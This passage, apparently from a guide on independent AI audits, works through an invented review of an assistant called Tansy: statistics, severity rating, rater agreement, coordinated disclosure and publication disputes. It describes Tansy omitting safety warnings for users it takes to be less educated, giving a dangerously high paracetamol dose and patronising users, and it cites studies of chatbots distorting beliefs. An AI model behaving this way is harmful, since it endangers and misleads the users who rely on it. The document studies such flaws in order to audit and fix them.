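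Miller brought the standard remedy, clustered standard errors, from the social sciences to tests of language models. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. For a paired test, the formula is

SE = √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (*d*_ic − *d̄*) )² ) / *n*

Here *d*_ic is the difference between the two versions of question *i* in template *c*, *d̄* is the average difference, and *n* is the number of pairs. The formula adds up the deviations within each template before squaring them, so the standard error is larger when those deviations tend to have the same sign.

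For a quick estimate, the team can divide the sample by 1 + 9ρ (the design effect), as it did for repeated answers to one question. Here ρ, the intra-class correlation, measures how alike the differences within a template are. If it is 0.1:

- The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9.
- The effective sample is 400 / 1.9, or about 210 pairs.
- The standard error rises from 1.98 to 1.98 × √1.9 = 2.73 points.
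- The 95 percent confidence interval widens to 6 ± 5.3, or about 0.7 to 11.3 points.

The gap is still barely significant. If ρ were 0.2, the interval would run from −0.5 to 12.5, which includes zero. The team can't estimate ρ precisely with only 40 templates, so it should report the interval for several values of ρ.

Repeating the same questions more times would barely help Tansy's team, who would learn more from new templates. Miller shows that repeating each question reduces only the noise in the model's answers, not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. In his example, endless repeats could remove at most two-thirds of the total variance, and ten repeats already remove 60 percent.

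The right width for the interval also depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces guidance the US standards agency published in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a test's questions from performance on the wider set of similar questions. If Tansy's team claimed only that the gap exists on its 400 questions, it could ignore how it had chosen them and give a narrower interval. But the developer's statement covers all users' questions, so the team needs the wider one. NIST also recommends mixed models, which separately estimate how much results vary between questions and between repeats of the same question. These models can give more precise results but rely on more assumptions.

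Clustering also affects how to judge a replication. Suppose another team writes 350 unrelated questions. The warning is missing only from the less educated version in 34 pairs, and only from the more educated version in 20. The gap is 4 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 8.1. The replication fails by SCORE's most common criterion, a significant result in the same direction. Yet the new interval easily includes the original 6 points, so the two results do not conflict. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise result, gives a gap of 4.7 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 8.0. The teams should agree before the replication to report this combined figure, or they may be tempted to choose whichever criterion suits them.

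### When access ends

Tansy's developer has promised to keep the reviewed version only until the review is over. After that, a second team may find that the model no longer exists.

With sealed logs, another team can reanalyze the results but not replicate them. The review team deposits the full record with the outside party that already holds the contents of its sessions, and prints the record's digital fingerprint in its report. The present agreement lets the outside party open the logs only after a suspected breach, so the parties add a clause giving access to a qualified team with a reason to check the findings. That team could regrade every answer and redo the statistics, but it could not ask Tansy anything new.

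To provide new answers, the developer can store the old version and run it on request while a reviewer watches. Tansy's developer agrees to do this for a year. The second team hands over its questions only when the run begins, so the developer has no time to adjust the model to them. The team includes 50 of the original questions to check that warnings are missing about as often as before, and it compares the fingerprint of the stored weights with the one in the record. The reviewer still has to trust that the computer on display is running those weights, even on a visit to the premises, although a visit reduces the risk that it is not.

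If the developer refuses, or has deleted the model, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep permanently, can serve as a partial substitute. A second team could train one on ratings that favour short answers to simply worded questions, and see whether it starts to drop warnings for users it takes to be less educated. A positive result would make the suspected cause more plausible, but it wouldn't show how often Tansy dropped warnings. A negative result wouldn't rule out that Tansy dropped them.

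The team should run the substitute on its own computers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* detected 37 changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models that companies were serving to customers. NAAIMES also warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for instance because one stores the weights with fewer digits to save money.

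## Rating how severe a finding is

The reviewers also rate each finding's severity, or how bad its consequences are, because the developer needs these ratings to decide what to fix first. A second team could confirm every figure in Tansy's review without settling how much the missing warnings matter.

### Why software security scales fit poorly

Security specialists already have a standard scale for rating the severity of a flaw, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Version 4.0, released in November 2023, scores flaws from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or higher is critical. The basic score depends on how an attacker would exploit the flaw and how the attack would affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems.

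Tansy's missing warnings involve no attacker and damage no computer. Under the definition that NVD follows, a flaw counts as a vulnerability only if it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. A reviewer could call a false belief about a user a loss of integrity, because the system holds wrong information, but the score would then measure the damage to the information and not to the person. Manipulation fits the definition even less well, since the system may be working as its developer intended.

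The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which runs CVSS, has dealt with part of this problem. The Hacker News (2023) reported that critics had complained that version 3.1 represented health and human safety poorly, and that version 4.0 added a Safety metric. But Safety is one of the "supplemental" metrics, which do not change the final score, according to a passage from FIRST's specification on the software site MetaCPAN. Judging by its statement in SecurityWeek, FIRST was also thinking mainly of industrial equipment and connected devices, so the metric suits a flaw that opens a factory valve much better than it suits bad advice about toilet cleaner.

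OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, has adapted CVSS for AI agents, which are systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. Its scale, AIVSS, starts from the CVSS score and adds points for ten features of the agent, such as acting without human approval or remembering earlier sessions. Each feature scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The formula is

score = (*C* + (10 − *C*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

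where *C* is the CVSS score and *F* is the total for the ten features. *T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to, and 0.5 if nobody has. *M* runs from 1 for weak safeguards down to 0.67 for strong ones.

If a reviewer scored Tansy's missing warnings this way, with *C* at 0, the ten features adding up to 3, and *T* and *M* at their default values, the score would be 10 × 0.3 × 0.97, or 2.9, which is low. A rude greeting would also score 2.9, because nothing in the formula describes the harm once *C* is zero. AIVSS therefore can't rank the findings of this review, though that is no criticism of it as a scale for attacks on agents.

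OWASP's advice on using scores is still helpful. OWASP warns against averaging them, because they rank flaws without measuring how far apart they are, and it treats two scores in the same band as equal. The factor *T* is a worse model because it lowers the score of a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, so a reader can't tell a minor flaw from a serious one with little evidence behind it.

### Anthropic's ratings of Claude conversations

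Two AI companies have measured harm in conversations without using a security scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower a user: distorting the user's beliefs about reality, replacing the user's value judgements, and taking over personal decisions or actions.

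Another Claude model rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe, using written definitions with examples. For distorted beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic was mild, supporting a questionable belief was moderate, and confirming a delusion, such as the belief that the government is plotting against the user, was severe. The model rated how vulnerable the user seemed on a separate scale, because being in a crisis is not itself a harm done by the assistant. The frequencies below are approximate and come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

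| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements left to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Decisions or actions left to Claude | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerable user | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

Handing over decisions was the most common of the three problems overall and at the mild level, but the least common at the severe level. Its rank in a report would therefore depend on whether the report counted all cases or only severe ones.

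These ratings describe what a conversation could do to someone. Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs that it had happened, such as a user who sent a message Claude had written and then regretted it. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of regretted actions in 0.018 percent. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant.

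To validate Claude's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven of the study's scales, which include vulnerability and three other risk factors. Claude gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and was within one level 96 percent of the time. Getting within one level is easy on a four-level scale, since a program that rated everything mild would be within one level of every rating except severe. Because only one person rated the conversations, the study can't show whether two people would have agreed with each other more often than Claude agreed with that person.

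Fifty conversations are also too few to show how often Claude wrongly rates a conversation as severe. Claude rated the 110,233 conversations that passed an initial filter and found severe distortion of beliefs in roughly 1,140. If it had wrongly given that rating to only 0.5 percent of the filtered conversations, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. In a separate check, the filter wrongly removed about 12 percent of the conversations that the full ratings put at moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat the results as precise.

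### OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment.

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

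The suicide figures are not quite comparable, because the figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones. Even so, each problem looks several times larger as a share of users than as a share of messages, so a reviewer should always state which share a rate refers to. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at over 800 million people a week, and 0.07 percent of that is about 560,000 people.

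The percentages describe users' states, which ChatGPT may not have affected. To judge ChatGPT's role, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses to these kinds of difficult conversations. They found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. These results don't separate undesired responses by severity, so a slightly cold reply and a dangerous one may count the same.

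The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of responses, which OpenAI calls fair. It also warns that for a condition affecting one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its prevalence figures are therefore rough, and OpenAI expects them to change as its methods improve.

### Rating by parts

Tansy's team borrows from Anthropic the idea of rating the harm and the user's vulnerability separately, and adds three more parts.

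| Part | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to one person | Annoyance or a little wasted money | Injury or loss that needs outside help | Death, or lasting injury or loss |
| Conversations affected in a month | Fewer than 100 | 100 to 10,000 | More than 10,000 |
| Reversibility | The user can put it right alone | Recovery takes weeks or needs help | Nobody can undo it |
| Vulnerability of those affected | Mostly people with other sources of advice | Many people with few other sources | Mostly children, ill people or people in crisis |
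| Chance to notice and object | The problem is obvious to the user | A user who checks elsewhere can find it | The user can't find it before the harm is done |

The vulnerability rating depends on who uses the product. Intigriti, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, says the same flaw with the same CVSS score can be far worse for a bank than for an entertainment app. Similarly, a missing warning about bleach would matter less in an assistant for professional cleaners than in Tansy.

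Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether they can notice a problem. According to Anthropic, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that Claude had rated moderate or severe for potential harm. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted out of line with their own values. But people who had come to believe something false, and seemed to have acted on it, still rated the conversations well. Tansy's users are in a similar position, since they won't complain about a missing warning if they didn't know they needed it.

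The team keeps the strength of the evidence out of all five ratings. CVSS used to count confidence in the report towards the score, but version 4.0 dropped that metric, as Spain's national cybersecurity institute explains in INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*. Tansy's team gives the evidence its own grade:

- **Strong:** the result has appeared in at least two separate runs and holds under every reasonable analysis the team has tried.
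- **Moderate:** a test that the team planned in advance gave a clear result, but a reasonable change to the analysis could weaken it.
- **Weak:** the team has only a few examples, or can't reproduce the result.

Two other findings from the review (also invented) show why the separation matters. In one pair of questions about children's medicine, Tansy gave the less educated version a dangerously high dose of paracetamol in three of ten answers, and the more educated version the right dose every time. When the team reworded the question, the error disappeared. Tansy also opens 70 percent of its answers to the less educated versions with a phrase such as "Don't worry, this is easy!", compared with 20 percent for the more educated versions. The team had not planned to count these openings, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that appears in all 40 templates and again in the repeat.

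| | Missing warnings | Wrong dose | Patronising openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to one person | Medium | High | Low |
| Conversations affected | High | Unknown | High |
| Reversibility | Medium | High | Low |
| Vulnerability | Medium | High | Medium |
| Chance to notice and object | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Evidence** | **Moderate** | **Weak** | **Strong** |

A single score combining severity and evidence might be similar for the wrong dose and the patronising openings, although they call for different responses. The wrong dose needs more testing immediately, and the developer could have Tansy tell users to check the packet until the results are in. The openings need no further tests, and the developer can change them when convenient.

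The missing warnings get Medium for harm to one person because the toxicologist expects most people who breathe the gas at home to recover, some of them after treatment. The study of 300 participants suggests that the warning affects what people would do. Of the 150 who saw an answer without it, 48 said they would add the bleach straight away, compared with 12 of the 150 who saw the warning. Participants reported only what they intended to do, and some people might still read the label on the bottle before pouring.

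### Estimating how many people a flaw reaches

According to the developer's totals, about 1,000,000 conversations a month need a safety warning. The developer also ran the team's probe on a sample of these and returned only the totals. Tansy took the user to be less educated in 20 percent of them. With a gap of 6 points, the number of extra missing warnings is

1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.06 = 12,000 a month

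The clustered interval for the gap, 0.7 to 11.3 points, gives a range of 1,400 to 22,600. That range covers only the uncertainty about the gap, and it assumes that answers within a template are as alike as the team thought. The probe's 20 percent could be wrong too. The 6-point gap was measured on questions in which users mentioned their schooling, which most real users don't do. If the 3.5 points from the steering test better reflect what happens when Tansy has to infer schooling, the figure is 7,000.

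The estimate counts conversations, not injuries, and one person may have several conversations. It also counts only the *extra* missing warnings. If 15 percent of less educated users' conversations lack the warning, that makes 30,000 a month, and the other 800,000 conversations, at 9 percent, add 72,000. Lowering the 15 percent to 9 would close the gap but still leave 90,000 missing warnings a month. The team rates the gap because the developer's statement is about equal treatment, but a reader who cares about safety also needs the larger number.

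Sharma and colleagues similarly estimated that, at a rate of 0.076 percent, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. They took the rate from Claude, though, and expect rates to vary substantially between assistants.

### When raters disagree

The toxicologist and the pharmacist each rate 100 of Tansy's faulty answers as severe or not severe. They agree on 80, and each calls 30 severe. Eighty percent sounds high, but two people who often choose the same rating will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

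κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both had assigned their 30 severe ratings at random, they would both have said "severe" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time and "not severe" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the time, for a total of 58 percent. So kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

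The disagreements are concentrated among the severe ratings, where they matter most. Both experts called 20 answers severe, and for another 20 only one of them did. Either expert alone would have listed 30 severe answers, including ten that the other did not consider severe.

The same calculation shows why OpenAI's 71 to 77 percent agreement is hard to interpret by itself. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if each clinician called half of the responses undesirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28, not much better than chance, if each called only a fifth undesirable. A reviewer should publish how often each rater used each rating, along with the percentage of agreement. For scales with more than two levels, such as Anthropic's, a weighted kappa can treat a disagreement between mild and moderate as smaller than one between none and severe.

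When Tansy's experts review the 20 disputed answers, they find that the toxicologist had imagined a small bathroom with the window shut, while the pharmacist had imagined an average one. The team adds a rule that experts should rate the worst outcome plausible in an ordinary home. The experts then rate 100 new answers, because agreement on the old ones would partly reflect their discussion. The team reports both values of kappa.

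### Disputes over ratings

The developer may want to fix the patronising openings before it investigates the dose, because they affect about 100,000 conversations a month. Multiplying harm by frequency would only hide the judgement that decides the order, which is how much worse a wrong dose is than a patronising opening. Nobody can measure that ratio. If the wrong dose occurs five times a month and is 10,000 times as bad, it causes 50,000 units of harm against 100,000 for the openings, so the openings come first. If it is 100,000 times as bad, the dose comes first.

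Tansy's team instead ranks findings by harm to one person, and uses the other parts of the rating to order findings at the same level. This protects people from rare but terrible errors, but engineers may spend time on something that almost never happens. The team accepts that risk for the wrong dose because a first check, using 50 new questions about children's medicine, would take only a day. If the check would take months, the number of people affected should count for more.

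The five parts also leave out harm to society. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI* about how people should report AI flaws, and the academic researchers among them said that severity ratings must separate individual harm from societal harm. Manipulation is the clearest example. An assistant that shifts each user's opinion of a policy by one point barely affects any one of them, but it could decide a close referendum. Tansy's missing warnings mainly harm individuals, though there is also something unfair about a popular product giving worse protection to people with less schooling, even when nobody gets hurt. The team describes this unfairness in a separate paragraph of the report and doesn't let it raise the other ratings, because the team has no evidence about effects on society as a whole.

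Tansy's developer asks the team to lower its rating of the missing warnings to Low, arguing that bleach bottles already carry a warning. The team had considered this when it rated users' chance to notice the problem, so the rating stays. A developer should be able to correct facts, such as the number of conversations, and the reviewers should change a rating if the facts behind it were wrong. But the developer should not make the final decision, because a lower rating may save it money. If the developer fixes the flaw during the review, the first rating still applies to the version the team tested, and the team can rate the new version separately.

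Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the scale for their own assistant, and a Claude model rated the Claude conversations. Sharma and colleagues published their definitions and the instructions they gave the model, so outsiders can apply the same scale to other assistants. Tansy's reviewers fixed their severity levels before they had any results, which makes it harder for either side to move a boundary afterwards. If the two sides still disagree about a rating, an outside expert who has seen neither side's rating will rate the finding, and the report will give all three ratings and the reasons for them.

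## Disclosing the findings

Tansy's reviewers have rated three findings: missing safety warnings, a wrong dose of medicine and patronising openings. Users may never learn of these problems if the reviewers tell only the developer, but publishing at once would give the developer no time to fix them. Security researchers face the same choice and usually use coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell those who can fix a flaw and then, after an agreed interval, tell the public.

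### Coordinated disclosure in software security

A researcher who finds a security flaw in a program reports it privately to the company that makes it. They agree on a publication date, the company writes a patch, and the researcher checks that it works. If other products contain the same code, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help warn their makers. The delay keeps the details from attackers until users can protect themselves, and the fixed date stops the company from postponing the repair indefinitely. Longpre and colleagues trace the practice back three decades and cite research in which disclosure greatly sped up companies' patches.

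They also explain that the practice suits AI poorly because a model's answers vary and its version can change without users noticing, whereas a program either has a given security flaw or doesn't. They counted only two entries on machine learning in CVE, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities.

A flaw in an AI system's model of people may have no quick fix. Tansy drops warnings for people it takes to be less educated, and no single line of code causes this. An instruction to ignore schooling might do little, as was the case for most topics in the study by Neplenbroek and colleagues. Retraining gets closer to the cause but takes weeks.

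Secrecy also protects Tansy's users less than it protects users of insecure software. Tansy can leave out a warning without anyone attacking it, and a user who knew about the flaw could read the label on the bottle. The case for delaying disclosure therefore depends on what the developer does in the meantime. A finding about manipulation can be more like a security flaw, because someone could learn from the details how to exploit it.

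### Notifying the developer and agreeing a date

The team reports the wrong dose by telephone on the day it finds the error. The evidence is weak, but a child could come to harm before a formal report is ready. The developer has Tansy tell users to check the packet. The team then tests Tansy with 50 new questions and finds no other wrong dose. Tansy could still give a wrong dose on up to about 6 percent of such questions, so the team lists the finding in its report as unconfirmed.

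The developer has known about the gap in warnings since it allowed the steering tests. Tansy's team now sends it a written notice of the full finding, which starts the disclosure period. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need the model, its version, the product or connection the user reached it through, and the user's location. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Tansy's team supplies all four details, along with the severity rating and 20 example pairs. It withholds the other test questions so that the developer can't improve its result by training on them.

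The developer expects to take eight weeks to rewrite its rating guide, collect new ratings and retrain Tansy. The parties add two weeks for a retest and two in reserve, and agree to publish after 12 weeks. The team estimates that the flaw causes 12,000 extra missing warnings a month, or about 33,000 over 12 weeks if nothing is done. It accepts the date only because the developer promises to add a filter within a week. The filter will add a standard warning to answers about dangerous products. If it is late, the team will publish a short safety notice immediately. The team will also publish early if someone is hurt or the flaw becomes public.

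### Checking the fix

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses licensed bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria. It recommends that reviewers describe what evidence would show that a problem is solved, then retest for that evidence and for any new faults the repair has caused.

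The developer reopens the team's access for two weeks. The team writes 400 new questions that share no templates and sends them to both the current version of Tansy and the version it originally reviewed, which the developer has stored. If the team tested only the current version, it could mistake easier questions for an improvement in Tansy.

| Version tested | Warning missing, less educated version | Warning missing, more educated version | Gap |
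|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed version, no filter | 60 (15%) | 40 (10%) | 5 points |
| Reviewed version, with the new filter | 12 (3%) | 12 (3%) | 0 points |
| Retrained version, no filter | 36 (9%) | 32 (8%) | 1 point |

The filter helps both groups at once, though it doesn't change the underlying model. Retraining shrinks the gap to 1 percentage point, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −2.1 to 4.1. That estimate is based on 22 pairs in which the warning was missing only from the less educated version and 18 in which it was missing only from the more educated version. The team therefore reports that it detected no gap in the retrained model but can't rule out one of up to 4 points. The retrained model still omits roughly one warning in 12, so the developer keeps the filter.

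With the repair, Tansy adds warnings to 14 of 100 questions that don't need them, up from 5, and people who see too many warnings may stop reading them. The developer changed the rating guide, dropped the suspect ratings and reduced the reward for brevity all at once, so it is unclear which of these changes helped.

### Warning others with the same flaw

A hardware chain uses Tansy's model in its own assistant, so the assistant almost certainly has the flaw. The team sends the notice to the chain and the developer on the same day. Two other companies bought ratings from the same contractor under a similar guide, so they may have the problem too. The team sends them a description of the paired test and suggests that they run it, without sharing any of the developer's data.

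An outsider would often struggle to reach all these parties. *FLARE-AI*, by Longpre and colleagues, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Only 3 allow anonymous reports, while 9 allow public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations. The forms range from 7 fields to 53. Only two forms ask whether the reporter has already made the flaw public or plans to, although recipients said they need this information to prioritise reports. The survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

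Another obstacle is that some forms limit what people can report. The Anthropic and Google forms in the survey accept only vulnerabilities, so a report of a missing safety warning might not qualify if no attacker is involved. FLARE-AI's own form accepts any flaw. That choice draws on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper by Longpre and others on how third parties should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI.

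A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the submission stops and the reporter sees guidance on the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Tansy's team would answer no to all three, so the missing warnings would count as a "hazard", a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

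The rest of the form depends on those answers. When the reporter names a model, the software suggests its developer and any relevant security bodies, coordinators and incident databases. It then sends the same machine-readable report to each recipient the reporter chooses. By default, the software keeps no copy. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves.

Among the 49 experts, from 32 organisations, those who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted detail. The final form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Security researchers tried early prototypes on flaws they had already found, which helped to remove confusing terms. Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, and most of the experts worked in North America or Europe. The form also doesn't prepare submissions for regulators,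 so using it would not fulfil a legal duty to report.

### Legal protection for researchers

Tansy's team has a contract that permits its tests. Someone who ran the same tests from an ordinary account could lose the account or face a legal threat. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a study of seven leading developers, found that none of them gave outside researchers comprehensive protection, according to a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Some companies restrict safety research in their terms of service, and some suspend researchers who report flaws.

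HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, defines a safe harbour as an organisation's promise that it authorises good-faith research and will not take legal action over it. Security researchers in the United States also have some protection from prosecution. According to CyberScoop, the Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges over good-faith security research under the main federal law on computer misuse. But research on bias or missing warnings does not clearly count as security research. In January 2026, HackerOne announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt.

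A company can only promise on its own behalf. GitHub warns in its safe harbour that it can't bind third parties. It says it will share details of a report with another affected company only after notifying the researcher and getting a commitment from that company. If Tansy ran on another company's model, a promise from Tansy's developer would not protect a researcher from a complaint by that other company, so a researcher without a contract should ask both for written permission.

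Protection for auditors can also be so broad that it excuses careless work. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to cover only auditors who follow established good practice, and they want someone to remain liable for any harm.

### What a review should say about itself

A reader can't judge a finding without knowing how the reviewers got it and what they were unable to check. Tansy's published report includes this statement:

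| Item | Entry in Tansy's report |
|---|---|
| Version | Tansy 4.2, with its system prompt, tested with filters on and off |
| Access granted | Outputs, activations, steering, reward model scores, preference data in a reading room |
| Access refused | Users' conversations (totals only); an interview with the supervisor who told a rater that brevity came first |
| Time | 30 business days, plus two weeks for the retest |
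| Team | Seven people, one of them a former employee of the developer and one with published views on the subject |
| Funding | A fixed fee from the developer, which an outside party held until the report was complete |
| Developer's changes | Two factual corrections and three redactions; the team rejected a request to lower a severity rating |
| Tests that found little or nothing | 50 new questions on medicine doses; steering towards "low income" |

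The last row shows readers that the team reported more than its striking results. The refused interview also matters, because without it the team can't say how far up the company people shared the supervisor's view.

Kalkar and colleagues ask for most of this and add that a finding should apply only to the version, purpose, users and safeguards that the reviewers examined, not to the developer or the product brand in general. They want reports to separate planned tests from exploratory ones, which in Tansy's case makes the patronising openings exploratory. They also treat "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a company can't pass a review by withholding what the reviewers need.

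Brundage and colleagues propose a standard order for audit reports: scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test before running it, and record each change to the procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the launch of a network of independent evaluators with the same name. The network has since issued AEF-1 (2025), a standard on the minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues cite AEF-1 when they say that a report should disclose limits on access and very short deadlines.

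None of these has become the accepted template. Attendees at a discussion summarised by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) were still asking how flexible a template should be, given how much evaluations differ. On 1 August 2026, the US government finished a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but it showed the framework only to selected companies, so reviewers who haven't seen it can't follow or criticise it. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* describes a request from more than 25 organisations to publish the framework.

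Evaluations vary in how much they disclose about their terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines a joint test of AI agents in which Kenya took part. The public record doesn't show how long participants' access lasted or whether they could renew it, so a reader can't tell whether Kenya could have repeated the test on its own. The terms of METR's work at Anthropic are clearer, since Anthropic has listed what METR can't see and what it may publish. Because that list comes from the company under review, METR's own reports should confirm it.

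### What to withhold

Publishing everything would harm some of the people the review is meant to protect. Tansy's volunteers sent questions about their homes and children, and an unusual spelling or detail could identify them, so the report paraphrases their messages. It follows the privacy terms agreed for the data audit when it covers raters.

Deciding which methods to publish takes more thought. UK AISI notes a tension between being open about methods and making dangerous abilities harder to reproduce. The paired test on warnings is safe to publish because it helps people find the flaw and is almost no use to an attacker. Suppose instead that the team had found a script that made lonely users far more likely to follow financial advice. The report could give the size of the effect, the kind of user and the type of tactic, and the team could share the script only with the developer and vetted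 researchers.

Trade secrets are the most disputed category. Anthropic gives details of computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, but Tansy's flaw probably began in training. The team decides each case by asking whether a reader could still judge the conclusion without the detail. In Tansy's case, readers need to know that the developer rewarded brevity, but not exactly how strongly.

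Reports can also come in several versions. Kalkar and colleagues propose five tiers, which would work as follows for Tansy:

| Tier | Who receives it | In Tansy's case |
|---|---|---|
| Full findings | The company and the body that oversees reviewers; a regulator or court if it has to act | All results, with the confidential training details |
| Case-specific findings | Those settling a dispute | Only the passages in dispute |
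| Findings relevant to one user of the system | Companies that deploy it | How the flaw affects the hardware chain's assistant |
| Anonymous, combined results | Standards bodies and policymakers | The type of flaw and the test that found it |
| Public statement | Everyone | What the team tested, the results and their limits |

When a report has public and private tiers, the most serious findings can end up only in the private ones. To prevent this, Tansy's team includes every finding in the public version, with its severity and evidence ratings, and withholds only supporting details. The team marks each omission and gives the reason.

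### Who approves the text

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. It adds that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

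Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with control their own conclusions and choose what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve full texts. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

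Companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who has worked inside one of them could carry its secrets to a rival. But if the developer has to approve the text, readers can't tell whether they are seeing all of the reviewers' conclusions or only those the developer was willing to print. A narrower rule can have the same effect. A contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, which gives the company a veto if it also decides what is confidential.

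Anthropic is developing three levels of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is at this level. At the second, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact passages, but the evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions. METR is at the third, with employee-like access and publishing rights similar to those at the second.

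The right to challenge a redaction in public is valuable because it lets evaluators warn readers that something important may be missing without revealing it. But it is weaker than a neutral party's decision, because the passage stays hidden even if the evaluator is right. For disputes over the substance of a finding, Kalkar and colleagues would bring in a separate panel of evaluators and keep any unresolved disagreement visible in the record.

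Tansy's developer gets ten business days to correct factual errors, mark confidential passages and write a reply, which the team prints in full. The developer asks for five redactions, and the team accepts three: the strength of the brevity reward, the contractor's name and a description of the developer's computers. The team rejects the other two, which would have removed the rating guide's example answer and the supervisor's message, because both are relevant to the suspected cause. The mediator named in the access agreement rules that the report may describe the answer and the message but not quote them.

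### Duties to report in late 2026

Whether anyone must publish a review depends on the product, the danger and the place. Kalkar and colleagues list the American laws on independent verification as of October 2026, including these:

| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires yearly independent audits of catastrophic risks at large frontier developers, starting in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Sets up state approval for verification organisations by 2028, but doesn't require anyone to use one |
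| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Starts a voluntary pilot with up to five approved organisations |

None of the four would force Tansy's developer to publish a review of household safety warnings. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require assessments every six months, but only for catastrophic risks at very large developers. A draft that Anthropic has put to Congress would have the government act only on an imminent catastrophe, such as one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Tansy's missing warnings could lead to many separate injuries without reaching such a threshold.

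Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report incidents once the rules for those systems take effect. An assistant for household questions probably doesn't count as high-risk. Longpre and colleagues note that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to have a process for coordinated disclosure, but that requirement concerns security vulnerabilities.

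Consumer or product safety law may still apply, and a reviewer should take legal advice before signing a confidentiality clause. Tansy's team made sure its own clause exempts reports to regulators and warnings about immediate danger.

### The finding record

Each finding in Tansy's report has a one-page record, so readers can understand the finding without the rest of the report. This is the record for the missing warnings, and all its contents are invented.

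| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Tansy leaves out safety warnings more often when it takes the user to be less educated |
| Statement tested | "Users whom Tansy takes to be less educated get the same safety warnings as everyone else." |
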